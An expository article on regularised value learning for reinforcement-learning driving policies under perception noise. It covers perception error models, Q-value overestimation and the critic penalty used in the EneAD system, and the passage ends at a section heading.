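# Regularised value learning for reinforcement-learning driving policies under perception noise

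## What does a driving policy see, and how can it be wrong?

A driving policy is a rule that maps a description of the surrounding traffic to an action, such as steering, braking or changing lane. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program finds this rule by trial and error. It drives a simulated car many times, receives a numerical reward after every action, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. As it learns, it estimates the long-run reward, or value, of each action in each situation. Regularised value learning adds a penalty or constraint to this process so that the estimates, or the policy that relies on them, stay within limits when training data are scarce or inputs are inaccurate.

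On a real road, a car's software estimates the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles from camera images, radar echoes and the returns of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). These estimates always contain some error. RL policies mostly train in simulators, which can supply the exact positions, and Turlej (2024) gives this as the reason they are often susceptible to the perception errors of real systems.

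### From sensors to an action

The usual setting is a modular pipeline. Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, describe a typical one. Six cameras and a lidar deliver raw data, a perception network turns the data into features of the nearby vehicles (position, orientation and so on), and the policy receives only those features. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the arrangement in two short equations:

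$$\tilde{W} = W + E, \qquad R = DP(W + E)$$

Here $W$ is the set of real objects around the car, $E$ is the perception error, $\tilde{W}$ is the resulting list of perceived objects, $DP$ is the driving policy and $R$ is the car's response. The plus sign is loose notation, since $E$ can also remove a vehicle from the list or add one that isn't there. In RL terms, the real situation is the true state, $s$, and $\tilde{W}$ is the observation, $o$.

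A car is travelling at 22 m/s behind a truck doing 18 m/s. The left lane is empty except for a vehicle 42 m behind the car, travelling at 34 m/s. If the car pulls out now, the gap closes at 12 m/s. The time-to-collision (TTC), which is the time until the two would collide if both kept their present motion, is therefore 42/12 = 3.5 seconds. If the perception network estimates that the vehicle is 45 m away and travelling at 32 m/s, the estimated TTC is 45/10 = 4.5 seconds. Errors of 3 m and 2 m/s are then enough to make a policy pull out if it has learned to do so when the TTC is above four seconds.

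Most errors of that size would change nothing, because no decision usually depends on them. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same camera detector at low and high image resolution and fed both outputs to a braking controller. Switching to high resolution changed the controller's braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Across their datasets and controllers, 34–62% of the switches that did change the loss made it worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but it mistakenly placed the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. Detection accuracy is therefore an unreliable proxy for driving quality, and a test of a policy has to measure what the car does.

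### How the policy learns what an action is worth

RL treats driving as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Xia and colleagues base their reward on TTC, speed, change of acceleration and how hard the car forces the vehicle behind it to brake, so pulling out in front of fast traffic is penalised even if nobody crashes.

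The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value that Xia and colleagues use, a penalty ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The Q-function adds up the discounted rewards that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and obeying the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

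Nobody can drive forever to measure that sum, so the program leans on its own estimate for the next state. After each step it forms a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it, usually by shrinking the squared difference. The relation behind this step is the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Say the car in the example pulls out with a reported gap of 45 m, earns a reward of 0.5, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 6. The target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. If the old estimate was 5.0, training pushes it up.

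A greedy policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value. If staying behind the truck is worth 5.4 and pulling out 5.9, the car pulls out. But those values are for the observed situation. In the true state, with the faster vehicle 42 m behind, pulling out might be worth only 2.1. The choice can therefore be bad even if every Q-value is correct, because the policy uses the values for the wrong state. The policy can also choose badly when the observation is exact but the estimated value of pulling out is too high, an error called overestimation. Either error can produce the same reckless lane change, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

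Methods in this literature often use a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which training draws random batches. Each experience records a state, action, reward and next state, and the program can learn from the same lane change many times. Because steering is continuous, the program cannot list all actions and pick the best, so many methods train two networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates their Q-values. Xia and colleagues add a discrete choice between going left, going right and keeping lane. Their actor proposes one action (a steering angle and a change of speed) for each option. The critic scores all three actions, and the car carries out the one with the highest score.

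### How perception goes wrong

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) sorts perception errors into four kinds: a real object is missing from the list of detected objects, the list contains an object that does not exist, an object has the wrong class, or its parameters (position, size, speed) are off. A perception error model reproduces such errors by taking the true traffic and returning a plausibly wrong version of it. The hard part of building one is knowing what was truly there. *Using Drones as Reference Sensors for Neural-Networks-Based Modeling of Automotive Perception Errors* used a drone hovering over an intersection to film eight hours of traffic as the reference for a lidar system on the ground.

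Distance is the best-known source of perception error, since a far vehicle covers fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points. For camera detectors, *LET-3D-AP* (2022) assumes that the spread of the error along the line of sight grows in proportion to distance. *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images* (2019) measured how well one lidar detector picked up a reference vehicle. Across three increasingly distant ranges, the detection rate fell from 97.0% to 80.9% to 25.3%, while the typical error in the vehicle's orientation rose from 2.3 to 16.4 degrees. But *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) found that camera detection also gets worse for very near cars, partly because the edge of the image cuts them off and partly because the training data contain fewer of them.

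A simple formula for distance-dependent noise comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. The observed range $\tilde r$ is the true range $r$ plus a random error from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero, whose standard deviation depends on the range:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \sigma(r)^2\right), \quad \sigma(r) = \min\!\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (k r)^2},\; \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

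The constant $\sigma_0$ is the noise at close range, $\sigma_{\max}$ is a ceiling, and Sun and colleagues choose the slope $k$ so that the noise reaches the ceiling at 150 m. They let $\sigma_0$ vary between 0 and 1 m and $\sigma_{\max}$ between 0 and 5 m. With values of 0.5 m and 5 m, the standard deviation at 42 m is about 1.5 m, so the 3 m error in the lane-change example would be about two standard deviations. Borrowing the formula calls for caution because it describes human drivers in the seconds after they take over from an automated system, and its linear growth comes from research on human perception. The formula resembles the assumption in *LET-3D-AP*, but nobody fitted it to a sensor.

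The formula draws a new error at every step. If software computed speed from two successive range readings 0.1 seconds apart, independent errors of 1.5 m would give a speed error of about 21 m/s, making the estimate useless. Sun and colleagues run the readings through a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each new measurement against a running estimate. Filtering removes errors that fluctuate from step to step but does little against persistent ones, such as when the camera places a vehicle 3 m too far back for several seconds. Real errors do persist, and the review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that predict each sensor error from the one just before it. It reports that recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier steps, can reproduce long-lasting correlations.

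Missed vehicles have the same time structure. In *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues model whether each object is detected as a two-state Markov chain, with probabilities of switching between detected and not detected from one frame to the next. These probabilities determine how long misses last, which a detection rate alone does not. If the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.5, the detector finds the vehicle half the time and an average miss lasts two frames. If that probability is 0.95, the detection rate is still one half, but an average miss lasts twenty frames. At ten frames per second that is two seconds, in which the vehicle in the left lane gains 24 m.

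Earlier simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues support this. They made error models by hand and had Apollo, an open-source driving system, follow another vehicle. Collision-free runs became more common as the detection rate rose to roughly 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered far more. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the error model detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track, so Apollo treated the pedestrian as a new object and could not estimate a speed. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, Apollo failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. A lane change looks more like the pedestrian case, because the decision depends on how fast the other vehicle is approaching.

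For *PEM*, the group fitted the error model to data instead of choosing its numbers by hand. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 nuScenes scenes and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the surroundings into zones of 30 degrees by 10 m, and each zone into four levels of visibility. Each resulting cell has its own switching probabilities and its own Gaussian error in range and angle. Then they simulated three urban scenarios 500 times for each sensor set-up. With only a front camera, the car came within one metre of the jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and within one metre of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6%. With lidar, alone or combined with the other sensors, neither happened in any run, though zero in 500 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The difference came from the camera model's errors in position, since it detected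 the pedestrian about as often as the other models did. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, position noise of up to 12% of the range had made little difference. The fitted model allows a constant bias as well as scatter, which may explain the discrepancy, though the two studies also used different versions of Apollo.

False detections are harder to model. *PEM* goes through the real objects one at a time, so it cannot produce a vehicle that isn't there. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to imitate three camera detectors on nuScenes, including their tendency to report the same vehicle twice at different depths and to make related errors for groups of parked cars. On a scale where zero means a perfect match with the errors of the detector DETR3D, the network scored 0.053 for position and 0.133 for velocity, compared with 0.479 and 0.601 for a fixed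 Gaussian plus random misses. Much RL work trains and tests with noise close to that fixed Gaussian.

Delay makes even a correct reading wrong by the time it arrives. Detectors can trade accuracy for lower latency, and *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (2023) identifies range as the most effective setting for doing so. Xia and colleagues deliberately use older readings to save energy. In easy scenes, their perception network processes only one frame in six at 20 frames per second, so detections are 0.3 seconds apart, and a prediction model fills the gaps. In that time the vehicle in the left lane gets 3.6 m closer, so without the predictions its last reported position would be wrong by that distance.

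### Three problems called robustness

A claim that a policy is "robust" can mean different things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, note that each element of an RL problem can be uncertain. The discussion so far has covered wrong observations, as when the vehicle behind is 42 m away but the list has it at 45 m. The dynamics can also change while the list stays accurate, because the road is wet, the car carries a heavy load, or the driver behind speeds up where the simulated drivers always gave way. Robust MDPs, an older line of theory, address changed dynamics by assuming the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set, while the agent still observes the true state. Finally, the rewards can change even though perception and physics are as expected, for instance because the engineers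 now care more about comfort than about speed. Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others, so a policy that copes with ice may still pull out because of a bad range reading.

Errors in observations can be random or worst-case. Random noise fits a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a fixed probability $O(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ given the true state $s$. The chance that 42 m is observed as 45 m is then the same whatever the policy does, so the noise can be averaged over. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies linear controllers with Gaussian measurement noise and detection losses that follow a Markov chain. It proves a condition under which the average squared driving error stays bounded, and applies it to adaptive cruise control.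 This guarantee does not extend to neural policies.

A worst-case error depends on the policy, so no fixed table can describe it. For example, an adversary might be allowed to shift the reported gap by up to 3 m and the reported speed by up to 2 m/s. These limits are the perturbation budget, often written $\epsilon$. Against a policy that pulls out above four seconds of TTC, the most damaging report is 45 m and 32 m/s. If the policy is retrained to wait for five seconds, no report within the budget triggers the manoeuvre in this situation. The most damaging error is then a different one, perhaps a report that makes a safe gap look too short and keeps the car behind the truck. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the observation probabilities of a POMDP cannot capture such errors, and they define a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) instead. If the adversary stayed fixed while the policy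 learned, a POMDP would be enough, because the adversary's choices could be written as an observation table.

Hanselmann and colleagues tested how detection errors affect a planner that had learned from human driving. When the planner received the most likely errors from a model imitating one detector, it planned a path into another object in 3.36% of scenes. When a search picked the most harmful errors that were still plausible under the model, the figure rose 85%, to 6.20%. For DETR3D, where they compared sizes, the errors in the successful attacks were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones, but they were badly placed. The 85% increase does not measure how often chance would place errors that way.

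### What the tests measure

Collision rate is the share of test runs or scenes with a crash, but studies count crashes differently. Hanselmann and colleagues count a scene if the planned path would hit something within three seconds, though the car never drives that path. RL studies usually let the simulated car drive on and count actual crashes. Definitions of success rate vary even more. In their 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues count any run without a collision as a success, so a car that never moves would score perfectly. Many RL benchmarks also require the car to reach its destination, so the same car would score zero.

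Crashes are rare in many test sets, so researchers also count near misses. Xia and colleagues report the percentage of time-to-collision values below four seconds. None of the methods they compared crashed, so their safety comparison relies on this percentage, which is a proxy and depends on the threshold. They measure comfort by the average change of acceleration, with smaller values meaning a smoother ride, and the effect on others by how hard the vehicle behind has to slow down after an abrupt manoeuvre.

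All of these measures should be read alongside average speed. A policy can lower its share of short TTCs by driving slowly and never overtaking, and a method that makes value estimates more cautious may produce such a policy. Results under noise should also be compared with clean performance, meaning the same policy's results when its observations are accurate, because a policy that loses little under noise may have performed poorly without it.

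## Why can value learning come to overrate aggressive driving?

Q-learning, the standard way of learning Q-values from targets like the one above, tends to overestimate them. Researchers have understood why since the 1990s, but it is much less clear why the error should favour overtaking over, say, needless braking.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose the next state offers three actions (go left, go right, keep lane), each truly worth 10, and a half-trained critic estimates them at 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The errors average to zero, but the target contains $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so it uses 10.5. With other errors, the largest of the three estimates would still usually be above 10, an effect called maximisation bias.

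Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out its size for $n$ equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between $-u$ and $u$. On average, $n$ random points cut an interval into $n+1$ equal pieces, so the highest point lies one piece, or $2u/(n+1)$, below the top. The maximum is therefore too high by an average of

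$$u - \frac{2u}{n+1} = u\,\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

which is $u/2$ for three actions. Errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ give almost the same answer. The chance that all three errors lie below $xs$ is $\Phi(x)^3$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and $\varphi$ its density. The expected excess is then

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 3\,\Phi(x)^2 \varphi(x)\,dx = \frac{3s}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85\,s.$$

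The shape of the errors hardly matters. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, traced the bias to Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a)\right].$$

The errors do not have to be independent either. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if $m$ equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of $C > 0$, the highest estimated value is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For three actions, this lower bound is 0.71 times the typical (root-mean-square) error.

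The bias depends on how close the actions are in value. Thrun and Schwartz show that it is largest when all actions are equally good and vanishes when the best action is so much better than the rest that no error can change the ranking. They expected it to be large in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and small in board games, where few moves are good. Motorway driving resembles navigation most of the time. On a half-empty road, any lane will do, so the bias is near its maximum, though a wrong choice does little harm. The bias is small behind a stationary queue, where braking is far better than any other action.

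Unfortunately the error does not stay on the half-empty road. The target for the previous state contains the inflated maximum, the target before that contains the inflated result, and so on. Let $b$ be the average excess in the Q-values. The maximum is then too high by $b + 0.85s$, and the new target by $\gamma(b + 0.85s)$. The excess stops growing when the two sides balance:

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 0.85\,s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{0.85\,\gamma s}{1-\gamma}.$$

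With $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess is about 0.76s after the first round of updates and about 5s after ten, and it levels off at about 7.6s. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would reach about 84s. These figures are for an unfavourable case, in which every state has three equally good actions and each round draws fresh, independent errors. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) derives the same upward bias for networks that learn by gradient steps, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes its backward spread as a positive feedback loop.

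Thrun and Schwartz saw the effect in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past an obstacle. No true value could exceed 1, the reward for arriving. With one type of network, the learned values often overshot their targets by 10 or more. Their best method learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98.

Overestimation harms driving when it is uneven, because raising every value in every state by the same amount would not change the ranking of actions. Van Hasselt's roulette experiment is an extreme case. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earned nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The value of walking away stayed at zero because that action ends the game, whereas a bet leads back to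 the table, so its target includes the inflated maximum.

### Unfamiliar actions and noisy readings

Random rewards are only one reason why value estimates are wrong. Positions, speeds and steering angles are continuous, so a critic is never trained on most combinations of state and action and has to estimate their values from the ones in its training data. For example, a critic trained only on overtakes with gaps of 60 to 100 m still assigns a value to overtaking with a gap of 42 m. Xia and colleagues point to this extrapolation error as a danger in driving, because an agent that misjudges an unfamiliar state-action pair can learn to prefer a poor action.

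An action's estimated value can be too low as easily as too high, but Van Hasselt and colleagues show how taking the maximum over actions turns such errors into overestimates. They took ten actions that were equally good in every state and fitted a curve to the exact true values of each, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The curves strayed from the true values where data were missing, and the highest of the ten was too high almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every data point but strayed further between them, so a bigger network won't necessarily fix the problem. The data always included the two outermost states, so the experiment only tested gaps inside the data. Errors can be larger still beyond the last data point, where there are no more data to constrain the curve.

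In actor-critic methods, the actor takes the place of the maximum over actions. Training pushes it towards actions the critic scores highly, including those the critic overrates, as Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*.

Sensor noise adds a third source of overestimation, because the target is computed from the next state as observed. Suppose that keeping lane is worth 5.4 whatever the gap in the next lane, and that pulling out is worth 5.4 at the true gap of 42 m and 0.3 more for each extra metre of gap, or 0.3 less for each metre lost. The true value of the state is then 5.4. If the sensor is equally likely to read 45 m or 39 m, pulling out appears to be worth 6.3 or 4.5. The maximum over the two actions is 6.3 in the first case and 5.4 in the second, an average of 5.85. The target is therefore 0.45 too high on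 average before discounting, even though the sensor's readings are right on average.

This last calculation assumes a critic that is correct for true states but receives noisy ones. A critic trained on noisy readings from the start can learn the average value of a reported 45 m gap, including the cases where the true gap is 42 m, which should remove much of this bias. The bias returns if the noise on the road differs from the noise in training.

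### From overestimation to aggression

None of this mentions speed or overtaking. The argument that the errors favour aggressive driving needs further premises:

1. The reward pays for speed immediately and at almost every step.
2. Collisions are rare, and their penalty arrives some time after the decision that led to them.
3. The agent tries risky manoeuvres less often than ordinary ones, so its estimates of their value vary more.
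4. The maximum favours estimates that vary more.

A numerical example illustrates the last premise. Suppose keeping lane is worth 10 and overtaking 9.5, so a well-informed policy would keep lane. The agent has kept lane thousands of times, so its estimate of that value has a standard error of 0.5. It has seldom overtaken, so its estimate for overtaking has a standard error of 2. The difference between the estimates has a mean of 0.5 in favour of keeping lane and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.06$. Overtaking therefore has the higher estimate about 40% of the time, compared with 24% if both standard errors were 0.5. When it does, its estimate is on average about 1.9 too high. The target for the preceding state is also too high on average, because the expected maximum of the two estimates is 0.6 above the true best value, compared with 0.1 if both standard errors were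 0.5.

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the error for overtaking would be four times that for lane keeping if overtaking were tried one-sixteenth as often. A difference of that size is plausible, for instance 25 overtakes against 400 stretches of lane keeping.

Rare collisions make the problem worse because they skew the errors, which a bell curve doesn't show. Suppose an overtake earns 1 point when it goes well and loses 50 when it ends in a crash, which happens once in a hundred times. Its true average value is 0.49. An agent that has overtaken 25 times has a 78% chance of never having crashed, and will then estimate the value at 1, about twice the true figure. The few agents that have crashed will estimate it far too low, typically at about −1. The errors still average out over many agents, but most individual agents overestimate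 the value of overtaking. If keeping lane is worth 0.8, most of them choose wrongly, even without a maximum in the learning target.

Xia and colleagues say their method drives more smoothly because it avoids overestimating the value of aggressive actions.

### Full speed past unfamiliar obstacles

The driving experiment in *Learning to Be Cautious*, by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), appears to have produced the predicted behaviour. The car moves on a small grid with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. It can accelerate, brake, cruise or change lane. It sees two squares ahead but can travel three squares per step, so it can reach a square it couldn't see. It earns 1 point for each square it advances, loses 2 for each square of ditch, and loses twice its current speed if it drives over an obstacle.

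In the familiar version of the task, obstacles appear only in the ditches. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks on this version to predict reward, then moved the car to a version with obstacles on the road. No training example covered this case, so the networks' predictions of the reward for hitting such an obstacle varied. Policies that maximised reward without accounting for this variation drove at full speed almost all the time. Other policies were trained against the worst few of 20 randomly drawn reward predictions. The more pessimistic the selection, the more slowly these policies drove. They also hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds.

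The car observed the obstacles correctly but did not know the reward. The training data clearly showed that speed increased the reward but contained no information about obstacles in the road, so the policy favoured speed. This example does not demonstrate maximisation bias, because the program calculated the values for each reward prediction by dynamic programming, which uses the known transition probabilities and repeats the Bellman equation over all states until the values stop changing. That leaves practically no sampling noise in the Q-values for the maximum to pick out.

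The difference affects which remedies work. More driving in the familiar task would shrink the random errors behind maximisation bias, but the car would still never encounter an obstacle. A method that only corrects the maximum would therefore leave this car driving at full speed. Of the errors discussed above, this one most resembles extrapolation error, but it occurs in the reward instead of the Q-function. The work appeared in a journal in 2025. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) have since studied the related case of agents that can observe the reward in some states and must generalise to states where they can't.

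### Do the premises hold?

Many driving agents are rewarded for speed. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (Gupta, Coleman and Siegel, 2020) rewards speed along the lane at every step, up to a limit, and subtracts a penalty when the car goes too slowly. It penalises a collision only when one occurs. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) also rewards progress at every step, with a higher reward for progress early in the drive. The agent loses 50 points for a collision and 50 for failing to set off in time.

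Whether penalties come late depends on how the reward is designed. The TTC term in the reward that Xia and colleagues use, for instance, penalises a close call immediately. When penalties do come late, they can lead to risky driving in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is a learning error. Each update carries a crash penalty back by only one step, so for a while the estimates for earlier actions include the gain in speed but not the crash. The second is discounting, because the discount factor the designers chose may give a distant crash little weight. A policy that takes risks for this second reason may have perfectly accurate Q-values, so correcting overestimation will not fix it.

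Value estimates for risky manoeuvres can be noisier, but an agent that learns by driving can partly correct the resulting overestimates. If it overrates overtaking, it overtakes more often, gathers data and revises its estimate. Underestimates can last longer because the agent avoids the actions it underrates. An unlucky early crash can therefore leave it too timid for a long time, rather than too aggressive. An agent that learns only from recorded drives can't test its estimates, so the risk of overrating unfamiliar actions is greatest for that kind of agent.

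Taking the maximum favours whichever action has the more variable estimate, regardless of speed, and under another reward that could be braking. If the policy is rewarded much more for long following distances than for speed, the agent learns to hang back and hardly ever brakes hard, so its estimate for hard braking is noisy. As before, that estimate will sometimes be the highest when hard braking isn't the best action, and the car will brake unnecessarily.

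Inflated values can favour continued betting in roulette, where the safe choice ends the game, but they can encourage caution in a driving simulator, where a crash often ends the episode. The crash's target then includes no future value to inflate, while the target for every surviving path does. If future values are 40 points too high, a manoeuvre with an extra 2% risk of ending the episode loses 0.8 points relative to a safer one, beyond the loss its risk warrants. More generally, Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024) note in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* that both overestimation and underestimation can improve learning, depending on the environment.

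Wrong observations do not consistently favour aggressive or cautious driving either. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic cone whose position is uncertain. Based on the true information, the car has a one-in-three chance of missing the cone if it drives on, and hard braking is better by 5/3 points. A perception error that places the cone almost certainly in the car's path increases the advantage of braking, the cautious choice, to 5 points. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), position errors of 10% of the distance to other vehicles made an RL policy drive slightly slower on average. The policy had no collisions, though hand-written safety rules were helping it.

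Grabowsky and colleagues found that missing vehicles can lead to either more aggressive or more cautious driving, depending on how the agent was trained. They deleted vehicles from the view of an agent that had trained with accurate perception. When the nearest vehicle ahead was missing, the agent mostly accelerated and always hit it. An agent that had trained with such deletions braked more and kept a greater distance. Both agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and does not take a maximum over Q-values. Inflated values aren't needed to explain the first agent's recklessness, since the road ahead looked clear. Aggressive driving under perception errors is therefore poor evidence of overestimation unless someone has also checked the Q-values.

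### Has anyone measured it in a driving agent?

In a simulator, it is simple to check whether the critic overestimates by comparing its estimate when the car chooses an action with the discounted sum of the rewards the car actually receives as the policy drives on. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this comparison on Atari games for DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. In the six games they plotted, the final estimates were consistently above the real returns, sometimes vastly, and in the two most extreme games the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Those agents learned by playing, so acting on their mistaken estimates had not been enough to correct them. Nauman and colleagues made the comparison for more than 60 actor-critic agents on 14 tasks in which simulated bodies walk or robot arms handle objects. Higher overestimation was associated with worse performance overall, but the strength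 of the link varied a good deal between tasks.

Such measurements appear to be rare for driving agents. They would also have to be split by manoeuvre to test the argument about aggression, because an average over all actions can't show whether the critic overrates overtaking more than lane keeping. *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (2021) and *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025) both use a critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, and both give reduced overestimation as a benefit. That is a reason to choose the algorithm, but it doesn't show how large the bias was in traffic.

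Collision counts give indirect, mixed evidence on whether overestimated values cause crashes. *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2022) compared five variants of DQN over 45 highway tests. Plain DQN averaged 12.73 collisions. Averaged DQN, which steadies its targets by averaging several earlier estimates, did slightly better at 12.33. Noisy DQN, which changes how the agent explores, did best at 11.55. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues designed to reduce overestimation, was not among the best three. If inflated values were the main cause of crashes in that simulator, Double DQN should have beaten plain DQN.

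## What does a penalty inside the Q-update do?

Double DQN changes how the program takes the maximum over estimated values. Another remedy keeps the maximum but adds a penalty that lowers an action's value if the policy would then behave unlike the drives in the replay buffer. Xia and colleagues use this penalty in EneAD, their driving system, which saves energy by switching between more and less accurate detectors. The driving policy therefore has to work with readings of varying quality, and the penalty is supposed to keep the driving steady despite this.

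### Three proposals and one choice

EneAD's scheme, in which the actor proposes one action per lane decision and the critic picks among them, comes from AUTO, an earlier system by the same group. In *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that a steering angle alone is ambiguous on a road with lanes, since a few degrees to the left can mean following a bend or leaving the lane. A separate proposal for each lane decision removes the ambiguity. In AUTO, each proposal consists of a steering angle between −60 and 60 degrees and a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). EneAD replaces that number with a change of speed. Before the critic picks, AUTO rules out any lane change that would leave the planned route.

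The actor determines how the car would change lane and the critic determines whether it does, so overestimation can harm both decisions.

BP-DQN, the algorithm on which AUTO builds, overestimated Q-values and sometimes failed to train at all, according to Xia and colleagues. They responded with a penalty in the actor's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = \sum_{p}\left[-\frac{\alpha\, Q(s, p, \pi_p(s))}{\bar{Q}} + \left(\pi_p(s) - a\right)^2\right]$$

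Here $\pi_p(s)$ is the actor's proposal for lane decision $p$, $a$ is the action the car took in state $s$ when it recorded the experience, and $\bar{Q}$ is the average Q-value in the batch. The Q-term favours proposals that the critic scores highly, while the squared term charges for distance from the recorded action. The weight $\alpha$, which worked best at 0.6, sets the balance. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of both terms, which would reward distance. The version above fits the purpose they describe.)

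As written, the formula compares all three proposals with the one action the car took. If the car kept its lane, the squared term also pulls the proposals for moving left and right towards lane keeping. The actual program may avoid this by comparing each proposal with its own predecessor, since its buffer stores all three old proposals. AUTO's critic has no penalty of this kind.

### From the actor to the target

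EneAD keeps AUTO's actor loss and adds a second penalty to the critic's target:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[Q(s', \pi(s')) - \beta\left(\pi(s') - a'\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is the action the current policy would take in the next state, and $a'$ is the action the car took there in the recording. Xia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 and $\beta$ to 0.4. For a reward of 1, a next Q-value of 10 and a squared deviation of 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 without the penalty and 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.4) = 9.64 with it.

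The lowered value then enters the target for the step before, just as an overestimate would. If the policy deviates by the same amount at every step, the value settles where

$$Q = 1 + 0.9\,(Q - 0.4) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = 6.4,$$

which is 3.6 below the unpenalised value. A lasting deviation therefore costs ten times as much as a single one. In the lane-change example, pulling out had a target of 5.9 and staying behind the truck was worth 5.4. To reverse that ranking, a one-off squared deviation after pulling out would have to exceed 1.4, but one that recurred at every step would only have to exceed 0.14.

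This term lowers the value of the earlier action, the one that led to $s'$, when $\pi(s')$ differs from $a'$. For example, pulling out gets a lower value if the current policy, once in the left lane, would drive differently from the recorded drive. The term does not directly push $\pi(s')$ towards $a'$, because it belongs to a loss that trains only the critic, and only the actor's loss updates the actor directly.

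This could plausibly make driving calmer. The policy has probably not settled yet in manoeuvres the car has seldom tried, so its proposed actions differ more from the stored ones and the penalty is larger than for lane keeping. In the earlier calculation, an agent that wrongly preferred overtaking overrated it by about 1.9 on average, and a squared deviation of about 0.5 at every step would cancel that. But the formula doesn't include speed or risk, so a policy that has recently learned to brake harder is penalised as much as one that has learned to accelerate harder.

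Whether 0.4 is a strong penalty depends on the size of the rewards. AUTO's average reward in its tests was 0.48 per action, which corresponds to a Q-value of about 4.8. If EneAD's rewards are similar, a lasting squared deviation of 1 lowers the Q-value by three-quarters, and one of 0.01 lowers it by less than 1%. Xia and colleagues don't report the typical deviation or results for any other $\beta$.

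### A penalty from offline learning

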